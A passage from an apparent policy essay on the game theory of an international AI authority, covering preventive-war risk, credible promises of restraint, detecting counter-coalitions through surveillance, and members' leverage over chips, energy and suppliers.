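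If the war in the first row also reduces the authority's payoff by 0.1, the authority can expect only 0.3 × 1.9 − 0.1 = 0.47 from fighting. Both sides would do better with a deal that gave the members the whole prize in the first period and 39 per cent of it in the second, which would be worth 1.35 to the members and 0.55 to the authority. But the authority would have no reason to hand over the 39 per cent once the second period came. The members know this, so the promise does not stop them from going to war.

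The result does not depend on who makes the later offer. If the members made it, they could give the authority only the 0.8 it would get by fighting and keep 0.2. Peace would then be worth 1.18 to them, still less than the 1.23 from war.

Powell derived a more general condition. War is unavoidable if the rising side's power grows by more, from one period to the next, than the two sides together would save by not fighting. For very patient states in a dispute that never ends, this becomes

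Δ(1 − w) > w,

where Δ is the increase in the rising side's chance of winning and w is the share of all future benefits that war would destroy. If war destroyed 20 per cent, a sudden increase of more than 25 percentage points would make it unavoidable. If war destroyed half, the increase would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. Six separate increases of 10 points would not meet the condition at 20 per cent, although one increase of 60 points would. The speed of the authority's rise therefore matters as much as its size.

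How long the damage lasts also matters. In Fearon's version of the model, war does a fixed amount of damage once, which becomes trivial if the winner keeps the prize forever. In Powell's version, war destroys part of the benefits in every later period. Permanent damage might deter members that feared permanent domination, but a few bad years would not.

### What members would lose by waiting

In Fearon's account, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. An authority far ahead in AI could raise the price of access, rewrite the voting rules or demand that members close their remaining laboratories. A promise never to use force would not address these fears, because the authority could get what it wanted through bargaining alone.

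The authority's promises become less reliable as its lead grows, even if it becomes no more hostile, because the members lose their means of punishing a breach. The authority would risk a great deal by cheating them while they have a good chance of winning a war, but very little once that chance has fallen to 10 per cent.

Voting rights and shared benefits can help if members have some other reason to think the authority will honour them. If the authority promises members half of the second period's prize, and they would get nothing if it broke its word, they need to be about 51 per cent sure that it will keep the promise to prefer peace. If it promises a third, they need to be 77 per cent sure. A promise of a quarter would not be quite enough even if they were certain the authority would keep it.

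Shared growth can make a smaller share acceptable. If peace would triple the prize in the second period and members could rely on receiving a tenth of it, peace would be worth 1.27 to them and they would not attack. This works only if war would prevent the growth. If members could capture the authority's AI intact and triple the prize themselves, war would be worth 2.49. A generous authority would therefore be safer from attack if nobody else could run its systems, but this would also make the authority harder for members to escape if it stopped being generous.

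Fearon also notes that the declining side would not need to fight now if it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms. A pact among members to resist specified abuses might provide this commitment, but they would have to honour it when they had little chance of winning. The rising side could also limit its new strength or transfer some of it to the declining side. Fearon interprets "compensation", the old European practice in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, as an example of this. An authority could similarly leave members enough chips and AI models of their own.

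### The choice at the founding

States could foresee all of this before signing the founding treaty. A government that gave up its national AI programme would also give up some of its power in every later negotiation. Powell discusses similar disputes over strategic territory, such as the Golan Heights in the 1967 war.

Powell describes Fearon's model of such disputes, in which states never fight if each small concession shifts power only slightly. The side gaining power keeps asking for a little more, and each demand leaves the other side indifferent between agreeing and fighting. War becomes possible when a single concession would shift power sharply, as surrendering a mountain pass might.

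A treaty that closed every national frontier project on the same day would cause such a sudden shift in power. States that expected to lose from it might refuse to join, or attack the international project before it had all its chips. A treaty that transferred capabilities over ten years would avoid the sudden shift and make war at the founding less likely. But the members might then give up their power gradually, without fighting ever seeming worthwhile. A slower transition could therefore be both safer and harder to reverse.

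The United States, now the leading AI power, would have a commitment problem of its own. By joining the authority, it would give up independent control of the source of its advantage in return for promises about the future. This gives it a reason to demand a majority of votes, as in Forethought's plan. That majority would reassure Washington but give the other members more to fear, since they would depend on American promises as well as the authority's.

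States left out at the founding would have the strongest motive to act, because they would face the same loss of power as members but without votes or a reliable share of the benefits. China is the obvious example under Forethought's plan. It could buy equity later, but it would have to decide before then whether to trust the offer.

The 1946 negotiations over atomic energy are the nearest precedent. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal that followed the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, would have let the United States keep its bombs until international controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up the weapons first. Each side would have had to weaken itself in return for something the other promised to do later, and they never agreed. The Soviet Union stayed out and tested its own bomb in 1949, and neither side started a war. One case cannot show how AI negotiations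 would end, but it suggests that a state is more likely to refuse than to attack when it still has time to build a counterweight.

### Who would strike first

While its strength was growing, the authority would have good reason to put off a war, unless it thought an attack was coming. Powell shows that pre-emption works through the same mechanism as preventive war, because a side that decides not to strike first gives its opponent the chance to do so, which is itself a shift in power. Fearon adds that no peaceful settlement can hold if the advantage of striking first is greater than the two sides' combined costs of war. He doubts that this has often happened, and thinks that even in July 1914 a first-strike advantage mainly made other disputes harder to settle.

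The authority would also have a preventive motive if a member came close to building a rival AI, because the authority would then be the declining side. If it could win a war with a probability of 0.9 now but only 0.5 after the rival system was ready, then with the same costs and discount rate as before, war now would be worth 0.9 × 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.61 to it. Peace would be worth at most 1.54, even if the authority made the later offer and the member accepted as little as it could get by fighting, so war would follow.

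Some treaty designs would give the authority a lawful way to act on this motive. A body with the power to stop illegal training could attack a rival project and call it enforcement. This would be right if the rival were really cheating, but leaders who had usurped power would also accuse members of cheating when they tried to restore the balance.

The two-period example treats the members as one state, which makes an attack by them look too likely. Suppose that five equal members share the prize, that any one of them could carry out the attack, perhaps by sabotage, and that the attacker alone bears the cost of 0.1. Each member gets 0.2 from peace. A lone attacker can expect 0.266 − 0.1 = 0.166, so it does better to leave the authority alone. Each of the other four would get 0.266 without doing anything. All five would gain if they divided the cost equally, but each would prefer someone else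 to bear it. Attacking alone would be just worthwhile for a member if there were three members, but not if there were four or more.

Free riding would thus protect a young authority from attack, whether the attack was rash or the authority really was becoming dangerous. The authority, by contrast, could decide to strike without having to persuade four allies.

### How likely a preventive war would be

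The most direct study of the question is Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They developed a framework of variables that shape the pressure for preventive war and applied it to AGI in three scenarios. They found the probability of war low in absolute terms, but thought a state relatively more likely to start a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one from forming. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. The newsletter Import AI summarises them as saying that AI will make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

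In the two-period example, the decision to attack depends on how far and how fast power will shift, whether the shift will last, whether an attack would work and how much the attackers would lose. Leaders would have to guess all of these. Doubt about the shift itself can change the decision. If the members thought there was an even chance that their odds of winning would stay at 0.7, peace would be worth 1.27 to them, and they would wait.

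If Burdette and Demelash are right about monopolies, members should worry more about being attacked by an established authority than the authority should worry about being attacked at its founding. But they base this judgement on scenarios and political reasoning, and it concerns rival states. An authority whose members all had seats on its board might find it harder to agree on a preventive attack than a national government would, unless one member had taken control of it.

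Other writers are more worried. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to a state about to develop superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of other states attacking it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as two players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but each side does better by choosing sabotage, whether or not the other cooperates. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. When Root includes dangers that both sides share, such as misuse or loss of control, cooperation can become possible again. These results depend on the payoffs Root assumes, so they show how war could make sense but not how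 likely it is.

History also gives no reliable rate at which shifts in power lead to war. A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if he was right, we would still need to know how many shifts in power ended peacefully. Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) counts 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. Critics have objected to his choice of cases, and a list that included less famous rivalries could produce a much lower rate.

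The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme, but the United States did not do so, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. States have been more willing to attack weaker countries, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and the United States did in Iran in 2025. These cases suggest that an AI authority would be in most danger while it was weak, and that it would be more likely to attack a small member than a large one. The American monopoly also shows that a government with an overwhelming temporary advantage may decide not to use it.

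War games provide a little more evidence. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which teams play governments and technology companies competing to develop AI. Its developers reported that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They concentrated on finding out how far American and foreign developers had progressed, and on building the government's capacity to understand AI. Players do not suffer the consequences of the wars they start, so the board game is better evidence that people will think of a preventive attack than that real leaders would order one.

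### Perception and deterrence

Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than what AGI can do. A state might attack an authority that was years away from a decisive advantage because it believed the authority's publicity. Mueller therefore advises a state that is ahead in the race not to exaggerate what AGI will do for it. An authority that needed money from its members, however, would be tempted to exaggerate.

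Mueller divides the ways of discouraging an attack into three groups:

- **Denial** means making an attack unlikely to succeed, for instance by hardening data centres, hiding them or building spare ones. The defender pays most of the cost in advance, and a single gap can waste the effort.
- **Punishment** means threatening to retaliate. The attacker must believe the threat, and the defender must be able to tell who attacked it, which is hard after covert sabotage.
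- **Reassurance** means making peace more attractive. Benefits work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave well.

Mueller notes that these can conflict, since a state cannot both minimise its vulnerability to attack and maximise it to reassure others. The conflict would be especially sharp for an AI authority. Underground data centres and secret backups would protect it as well from members with good reason to act as from a member that panicked. If it stayed vulnerable, members would have less to fear from waiting, but one frightened government could do a lot of damage.

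Members could also reduce the pressure to fight now by becoming better able to survive the authority's lead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States do this, whoever wins the race, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. In the two-period example, a state that did this would have a better chance of winning later, and so less reason to fight now.

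### Whether an authority could promise restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use AI to destroy them as independent states, even if it became able to. They identify two problems that would also affect an international authority.

The first is the power-shift problem. A promise has to remain believable after the state that made it has become far stronger. Good behaviour while other countries can still retaliate is weak evidence of how a state will behave when they cannot, and a fine that seems enormous today might be trivial to whoever controls advanced AI.

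The second is the type-shift problem. Most models of signalling assume that a state's intentions stay the same, but governments change, and leaders who sincerely reject domination may change their minds once it becomes easy. An authority's board would change too, and if one member captured the authority, its intentions could change suddenly.

States usually try to prove their intentions through costly signals, which are actions that an insincere state would lose too much by imitating. Patell and Guest consider four kinds. The last column of the table applies their analysis to an authority.

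| Signal | How it works | Weakness when the lead may become decisive | Would an authority do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise that is costly to break | A dominant power may no longer care about its reputation | Partly: a charter defines a breach, but no voters can punish the leaders |
| Sunk costs | A payment now, whatever happens later | An aggressive power would pay it too | No |
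| Instalment costs | Payments later, whatever happens | The same | No |
| Reducible costs | A payment now, which good behaviour recovers | The payment may be too small to matter later | Yes, at first: members could hold its chips |

Sunk costs fail as a signal of restraint because an aggressive authority has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early war. If a restrained authority would gain 10 from being left in peace and an aggressive one would gain 100, the aggressive authority would accept any loss that the restrained one would accept.

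Public promises are somewhat more credible. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that assurances can be credible when leaders would suffer politically for breaking them. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival if the United States benefited. Citizens of member states might be angrier if the authority broke a promise, because they would be the victims, but they could not vote its leaders out.

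A deposit with a third party is the most promising of the reducible costs. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a jurisdiction it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. An authority with data centres spread over its members' territory would have made such a deposit from the start, whereas the United States would have to move chips abroad. The deposit would lose its value if the authority later built enough capacity elsewhere or became able to take the chips back by force.

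Foreclosure guarantees would go further and make domination impossible. The authority's AI might lack the necessary abilities, or refuse to use them whoever gave the order. Patell and Guest describe four obstacles:

1. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably.
2. Other states would have to verify both the systems they know about and the absence of secret ones.
3. AI that does ordinary research may invent things that are also useful as weapons.
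4. Each AI system may help to build the next, so the guarantee would have to survive every new generation.

An authority would have an advantage with the second obstacle. The United States has reasons to hide its research from China, but an authority's members could place their own experts in its laboratories and read its records. This would help only while the authority's leadership let them in, and they could still miss a project that the leadership had hidden from the board. The other three obstacles are technical, and an authority would have no obvious advantage in overcoming them.

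A future board could also undo a guarantee, since Forethought's draft treaty lets a supermajority rewrite the AI's constraints. The founders could make the guarantee permanent, but then nobody could correct it if it was badly written. Patell and Guest point out that many researchers consider the ability to change an AI's goals necessary for preventing accidents. The founders of an authority meant to make AI safe would be reluctant to give up that ability in order to make the authority less threatening.

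Patell and Guest think restraint is much easier to demonstrate when rivals are uncertain. Members might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the authority will get one, or that the authority would use it against them. Its promises then only have to make peace look better than war. If members also expect to catch up eventually, the promises only have to last until they do.

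## Detecting and stopping a counter-coalition in advance

An authority that could break up every hostile coalition before it was ready would have little need to win wars or keep promises. Good surveillance might seem enough for this, but the word covers several different tasks. To stop a coalition in advance, the authority would have to:

1. collect information about the plan, such as messages, chip shipments or the movements of officials;
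2. recognise that the information points to a hostile plan;
3. prove this to the people who must approve or carry out a response;
4. act before the coalition is ready, and effectively enough to stop it.

If the authority fails at any of the four, the coalition has a chance to succeed. In 1973 Egypt and Syria secretly planned a joint attack on Israel, which had defeated them in 1967. Israeli intelligence saw their armies gathering near the front lines, and in late September King Hussein of Jordan warned the prime minister, Golda Meir. Senior analysts still thought war unlikely because they believed Egypt would wait for better aircraft, and they mistook its preparations for an exercise. A firm warning from an Egyptian source arrived only on the night before the attack. Meir then rejected a pre-emptive air strike, partly because she feared that the United States would not help a country that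 had fired first. Israel had collected plenty of information but recognised the plan too late, which left only hours to convince anyone else.

Leaders who had seized power would have fewer people to convince, since they would not wait for a vote. They would still need the staff who carried out their orders and any member whose territory or forces they had to use. Proof also takes time. In the earlier inequality b < d + r, a coalition finishes first if its breakout time (b) is shorter than the time the authority needs to discover it (d) and stop it (r). Better sensors shorten d, but they do little to shorten r if the authority then spends six months persuading its members.

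### What a verifier of AI limits could see

Strong states usually have to spy to learn what others are building. An authority that verified limits on AI would have a legal right to much of this information. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power consumption, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then check what the chips were computing, at least at first through continuous physical access. The draft also restricts some kinds of AI research, so verifiers would interview researchers.

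Each kind of access has a legitimate purpose, but it could also reveal other things. The last column of the table is inference.

| What the authority checks | Why it needs to know | What else it could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip shipments | To find unregistered data centres | Which laboratories and armed forces are expanding |
| Activity and power use in data centres | To tell training from ordinary use | How much computing a member's military relies on, and where |
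| Researchers' work | To find banned research | Who advises a government, and who has moved to secret work |
| Software and training data | To judge what a model can do | Weaknesses in the systems that defend the member |

Scher and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback of their plan that verification could leak sensitive information. They would give the access needed for verification to a body that does not develop frontier AI. A monopoly authority would have both that access and the best AI for analysing the results.

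This access would help inspectors find a rival AI project much more than it would help them find a coalition that did not need one. Six foreign ministers could agree to withhold money or territory from the authority without using any chips that inspectors could check.

### Transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because monitoring good enough to verify a limit may also expose a state's defences. In their model, one state could arm and another monitors it. A deal requires monitoring that catches cheating often enough to deter it, but does not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own forces.

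As an illustration, suppose a state would gain 10 by cheating unnoticed and lose 15 if inspectors caught it. It has no reason to cheat if they would catch it at least 40 per cent of the time. If inspections endanger the state only once they can catch 70 per cent of cheating, the two sides can agree on any level between 40 and 70. If inspections become dangerous at 30 per cent, no level works, and the two sides will arm even though both would prefer a deal.

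Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived in them. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding something. A member of an AI authority could face the same problem, because a government that shut inspectors out to protect its defences would look just like one that was plotting.

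The problem may be especially acute for AI. In a chapter of Kreps and colleagues' 2025 collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and both are spread throughout the economy. The idea comes from their 2023 paper *Dual Use Deception*, which compared the major weapon technologies of the past 150 years. International inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about the country's conventional forces. But to verify limits on a general-purpose AI model, they would probably need to see its algorithms and training data, and how its owner uses it, which could expose military and commercial secrets.

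This argument applies most strongly to limits on how states use AI. An authority with a monopoly might only have to count chips, as Emery-Xu and colleagues pointed out, and counting chips reveals less than reading code. Counting is enough only while frontier AI needs many chips. If better algorithms reduced that number, inspectors would have to look more closely at research, and the trade-off would get worse.

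Members' exposure could also grow without any change in the inspections, because better AI could extract more from the same power records and interviews. Members might accept openness that is safe in the authority's first year but leaves them exposed by the fifth. They could then shut the inspectors out, but everyone would see it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that closes itself before arming provokes an immediate response, although it avoids fighting while its opponent can see inside.

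Coe and Vaynman note that an independent monitor could in principle remove the trade-off by reporting only whether a state had complied. States would have to trust that the monitor was impartial and that no rival had penetrated it. An AI authority could play this role, but if one member captured it, that member's intelligence service would gain every other member's inspection records. Fear of this might keep some states, though not necessarily all, from joining. In a later book, Vaynman argues that adversaries who expect deception sometimes accept intensive verification as a calculated risk when domestic political change has made the future uncertain.

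### Six governments and one secret

Even without inspections, a large coalition would find it hard to keep its plans secret, so one large enough to defeat the authority may have too many members to avoid detection. Suppose six governments are plotting against the authority, and each has a 20 per cent chance of giving the plot away through a leak, an intercepted message or an official who changes sides. If these chances are independent, the plot stays secret with probability 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. With three governments the probability is about 51 per cent, and with twelve it is about 7 per cent.

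The result depends heavily on whether each government's risk of exposing the plot is independent of the others'. If the only danger were a single weakness that would expose all six at once, the plot would have an 80 per cent chance of staying secret. Secrecy also becomes less likely over time. If each government had a 20 per cent chance of giving the plot away every year, the six would have only a 7 per cent chance of keeping it secret for two years.

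Exposing the coalition is only the first of the four steps. If the authority then had an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at each of the other three, it would stop the coalition about 38 per cent of the time (0.74 × 0.8³). Although the authority would probably expose the six governments' plan, they would still have a better than even chance of going ahead with it.

The history of codebreaking suggests that 20 per cent could be too low for a government with poor security. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Japan asked for seven tons of large warships for every ten American tons. American codebreakers read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and learned that Japan would accept six if pressed. The American negotiators held out and got six. An authority that could read members' messages might learn the smallest bribe that each would take to stay out of a coalition.

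States have also unknowingly bought compromised equipment. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments, including American allies, and rigged many of the machines so that they could read the messages. An AI authority might not need to rig anything, because a ministry that drafted its plans with the authority's AI, on the authority's computers, would be giving it those plans.

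These cases are strong evidence that states can read one another's secrets for years, even those of friendly states. They don't show how often such efforts succeed, because governments rarely publish their failures and some successes are probably still secret.

Reading a message is also easier than proving what it contains. In January 1917 Germany secretly offered Mexico an alliance if the United States entered the First World War against Germany. British codebreakers intercepted the offer, but showing it to the Americans could have revealed that Britain had broken a German code and was reading traffic on a cable that American diplomats used. Britain waited more than a month and obtained another copy in Mexico to disguise its source. Many Americans still suspected a forgery until the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, admitted sending the message. Coe and Vaynman call this kind of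 problem a disclosure dilemma. A state that publishes evidence of cheating may lose its ability to detect more of it, or give others less reason to comply.

### Mostly false alarms

Recognising a hostile plan is hard when nearly everything the authority watches is harmless. Suppose it monitors 1,000 projects in member states, and 5 of them are hostile. It would flag 90 per cent of the hostile projects, but also 2 per cent of the harmless ones.

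| | Number of projects | Average number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 5 | 4.5 |
| Harmless | 995 | 19.9 |
| All | 1,000 | 24.4 |

Only about 18 per cent of alarms are true (4.5 of every 24.4). The monitors rarely misjudge a project, but there are so many harmless projects that these errors produce far more false alarms than true ones.

The authority could check each flagged project again. If the second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, about 91 per cent of the remaining alarms would be true, but the two checks together would miss almost one hostile project in five. Real checks would probably be less independent, because a secret but lawful military laboratory that looked suspicious once would probably look suspicious again.

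An authority that acted on every first alarm would punish about 20 innocent projects for every 4 or 5 hostile ones. Coe and Vaynman point out that false alarms make an arms deal harder to sustain, because a state may be punished even if it complies. Members that had obeyed and lost their data centres anyway would have a strong reason to join the next coalition.

Accurate warnings do not always lead to action either. National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, complains that the US government is typically reluctant to call out violations by its opponents because it wants to protect the arms control process. This claim has long been disputed, but the leaders of an authority that drew its income and legitimacy from a treaty might also hesitate to announce that important members were breaking it.

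### Surveillance of people and of governments

The best measurements of what AI adds to surveillance come from inside China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether police purchases of facial-recognition AI reduced local unrest. Police buy more of it after local protests, so simply comparing places with more and less AI would be misleading. The researchers therefore tested whether weather that makes protests more likely had less effect where the police already had more AI.

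A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and AI bought together with high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half. AI bought by other local agencies made no clear difference, and cameras alone did not effectively suppress unrest. The last result fits the distinction between collecting information and recognising what it means, since the cameras supplied images that the AI could interpret. The estimate for AI without cameras is fairly imprecise, and in two of the four versions that Beraja and colleagues report it is significant only at the 10 per cent level. They caution that China's political stability does not come mainly from AI.

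Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that a dictator who cannot tell committed opponents from people with milder complaints has to keep everyone content, for instance by spending on welfare. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, it is cheaper to arrest them. Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police surveillance system that reached different counties at different times. Where it arrived, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists, and provided fewer public goods.

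An authority might behave similarly. It would have reason to treat all members well while it could not tell which of them were likely to lead a coalition. If it could identify the two or three ringleaders, it could punish them and reduce the other members' benefits.

Both studies are a loose guide because governments differ from protesters. The authority cannot arrest a country the way police arrest an activist, and governments have their own armies, diplomats and counter-intelligence services. They are also few and already known to the authority, so it would have no use for facial recognition in crowds and would instead want to know what a small number of officials intended to do. Xu also limits the theory to stable dictatorships, and most of the founding members in Forethought's plan would be democracies. The findings carry over best to individuals, such as the ministers and generals who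 would have to organise a coalition. An authority that could identify and discredit those people might not need to confront their governments.

Cyber espionage is closer to what the authority would need, and AI is quickly getting better at it. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that the models' ability to complete cyber tasks on their own was growing faster than earlier trends implied. Passing such tests is still much easier than reading a cabinet's messages undetected for months. AI also helps defenders find and fix weaknesses, but an authority with a monopoly would decide how much of that help its members received. Its advantage in espionage could therefore grow even if AI helped attackers and defenders equally.

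### What better surveillance might not overcome

A government that knows the authority is watching can try to mislead it. In 1944 Germany collected a lot of information about the coming invasion of France, but the Allies had planted enough false evidence to make Hitler expect the main landing near Calais. He still expected it there weeks after the Normandy landings. Better AI might notice inconsistencies that human analysts miss, but it could also help produce more convincing lies, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

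Some decisions are also impossible to predict, however much the authority knows. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match. An opponent who can predict a player's reasoning will win every round, unless the player tosses the coin in private. The player then wins half the time, because nothing in their past reveals how the coin will land. Deciding at random would help a single government more than a coalition, whose members have to tell one another what they have decided. It also would not hide preparations made before the decision.

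Open resistance does not depend on secrecy. In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle announced that France would leave NATO's integrated military command and that allied forces had to leave French territory. They were gone by April 1967. The United States knew about his plans for a year, but it had no acceptable way to stop an ally from doing something it had a right to do. Members of an AI authority could likewise vote against it, take it to court or announce together that they would stop cooperating. Surveillance would warn the authority and give it time to offer bribes or make threats, but that might not be enough if the members controlled something it needed.

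The founders could also restrict what the authority may monitor. Coe and Vaynman give the example of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases. Such exemptions protect a state's defences, but they leave inspectors less certain that it is complying. Legal limits also depend on whether the authority's leadership is willing to obey them, so they would be weakest after a usurpation.

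Physical limits on what a monitor can record are harder to ignore. American and Soviet negotiators disagreed about inspections for years before agreeing to the 1987 treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. They succeeded partly because the Americans found a less revealing way to monitor a missile factory, using a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without showing the technical details of permitted ones. If an AI authority's sensors recorded only whether a data centre was training a forbidden model, its leaders could not later find a member's military secrets in the records. Vaynman and Volpe's argument suggests that such a sensor would be much harder to design for AI than for missiles.

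### Discontent that nobody shows

Surveillance could prevent a coalition without uncovering a plot, by leading states to hide their opposition. Xu draws on the economist Timur Kuran, who explained in 1991 how people who hide their opposition to a regime also hide it from one another, so each sees a seemingly contented public and concludes that resistance would be hopeless. In the game with ten states, the same concealment would lower every state's estimate of how many others would resist.

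Suppose six governments are equally unhappy with the authority but differ in courage. The first would criticise it publicly even if no one else did. The second would do so once one other government had, the third once two had, and so on. The first government speaks, the second follows, and soon all six have spoken. But if the authority's surveillance frightens the first government just enough that it also waits for another to go first, nobody speaks. All six would then appear loyal, even though the other five have not changed.

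Kuran's argument also implies that rulers can misjudge their own support. If members only pretended to be content, the authority might be as surprised as everyone else when one public complaint set off many more. It could avoid this by reading members' private messages. It would then know how widespread the discontent was while the members did not, and that advantage might protect it better than any ability to punish them.

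Governments have more ways to learn about one another than frightened citizens do. Their diplomats meet in private, and a secret ballot with one vote per state could show how many members had lost confidence in the leadership without revealing which ones. Surveillance can also provoke resistance. In Nandong's model, from *State surveillance and collective dissent*, surveillance can create a climate of fear, but it can also increase dissent and help citizens coordinate when they have access to public information.

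If the authority published evidence of a plot in order to justify punishing the plotters, it would also show all other unhappy governments that they were not alone.

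## Dependence on members' chips, energy and territory

Member states that controlled something an AI authority needed could openly withhold it, so they would not have to plot in secret. An authority founded with today's technology would depend on its members for chips, electricity, land and staff. But this dependence would give members leverage only if a cutoff hurt the authority more than it hurt them, and if the authority could not quickly find a substitute.

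### Who loses less from a break

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how trade can give one country power over another. When two countries stop trading, both lose, but rarely equally. If a break would cost one country a tenth of its income and the other almost nothing, the second can credibly threaten to stop trading. Hirschman thought that trade creates this kind of power even when neither government seeks it.

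A country's power in Hirschman's sense can differ a good deal from the size of its economy. The economists David Yang and Ernest Liu have measured how much influence countries could gain by threatening to disrupt trade. According to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), they found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. An authority with a large income and the world's best AI could also be weak if only one country could sell it chips.

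The political scientist R. Harrison Wagner disputed the theory in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988), using bargaining theory to argue that being less dependent does not by itself bring political influence. Suppose a trade in chip-making machines is worth 100 a year to the Netherlands and the authority together, and the Netherlands, which needs the trade less, has already negotiated a price that gives it 70. If it also wants the authority to reverse a decision, it has to offer something in return, such as a price that gives it only 60. Both sides gain from this exchange only if the authority loses less than 10 from the reversal and the Netherlands gains more than 10 from it. The same condition would apply if the Netherlands had started with 30 instead of 70.

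If the Netherlands broke off the trade instead, it would lose 70 and the authority only 30. A supplier that has already used its strong position to get a good price therefore has a weaker threat. Hirschman later doubted that trade gave as much influence as his book had implied, although Wagner notes that his reasons were different.

Wagner's condition is easy to meet when members object to a single decision, since the authority may lose little by reversing it. It is very hard to meet when members want leaders who have usurped power to give it up, because no discount on chips would compensate those leaders. Members could still withhold supplies in that case, but to weaken the authority rather than bargain with it. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, similarly distinguishes coercion, which is meant to change a government's policy, from attrition, which is meant only to reduce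 what the government can do.

Some suppliers matter far more than others. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, point out that global networks of money, goods and information tend to develop hubs that carry most of the traffic. A state with authority over a hub can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect, but only if it has suitable laws and institutions at home. The United States and its allies could order the hubs of financial messaging to exclude a country. In internet communications, the United States could make companies hand over information but had no institutions for cutting other states off. A company on a member's territory therefore gives that member little leverage over an AI authority unless the member can lawfully order the company to stop selling. The Netherlands already can, because exporters of its most advanced chip-making machines need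 a government licence.

Fishman sets three tests for a true chokepoint. One country or a close coalition must have a near monopoly, buyers must have no substitute in the short term, and the supplier must be able to inflict much more harm than it suffers. American tariffs fail the first test because the United States buys only about 13 per cent of the world's imports. Medical masks failed the second test. China supplied about three-quarters of American mask imports in January 2020, but American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year.

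### What the authority would need, and from whom

The AI supply chain has many points that might pass these tests. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Nvidia, an American company, has more than 85 per cent of the AI chip market, according to Fishman, but other companies make the chips it designs.

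The table covers an authority that starts with today's suppliers. The market shares are approximate and mostly from 2025, and the times are rough estimates.

| Input | Who controls it | How soon withdrawal would hurt | How the authority could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, sells about 40 to 50 a year; Zeiss in Germany makes the mirrors | One to two years for new machines, but weeks or months if ASML stops servicing old ones | Develop its own, perhaps over a decade |
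| Chip fabrication | TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan | Deliveries stop at once, but installed chips keep working | Expand plants in the United States and South Korea, over three to five years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States; SK Hynix has more than half the market | Weeks or months, because AI chips need it | Buy from the remaining makers, which need two or three years to expand |
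| Materials | Japan makes most of the light-sensitive coatings for EUV; China refines about 90 per cent of rare earths (Fishman) | Months, depending on stocks | New refineries and mines, over two to nine years |
| Electricity | Host states and their grid operators | A day or two, once backup fuel runs out | Its own power stations, though large gas turbines can take years to arrive |
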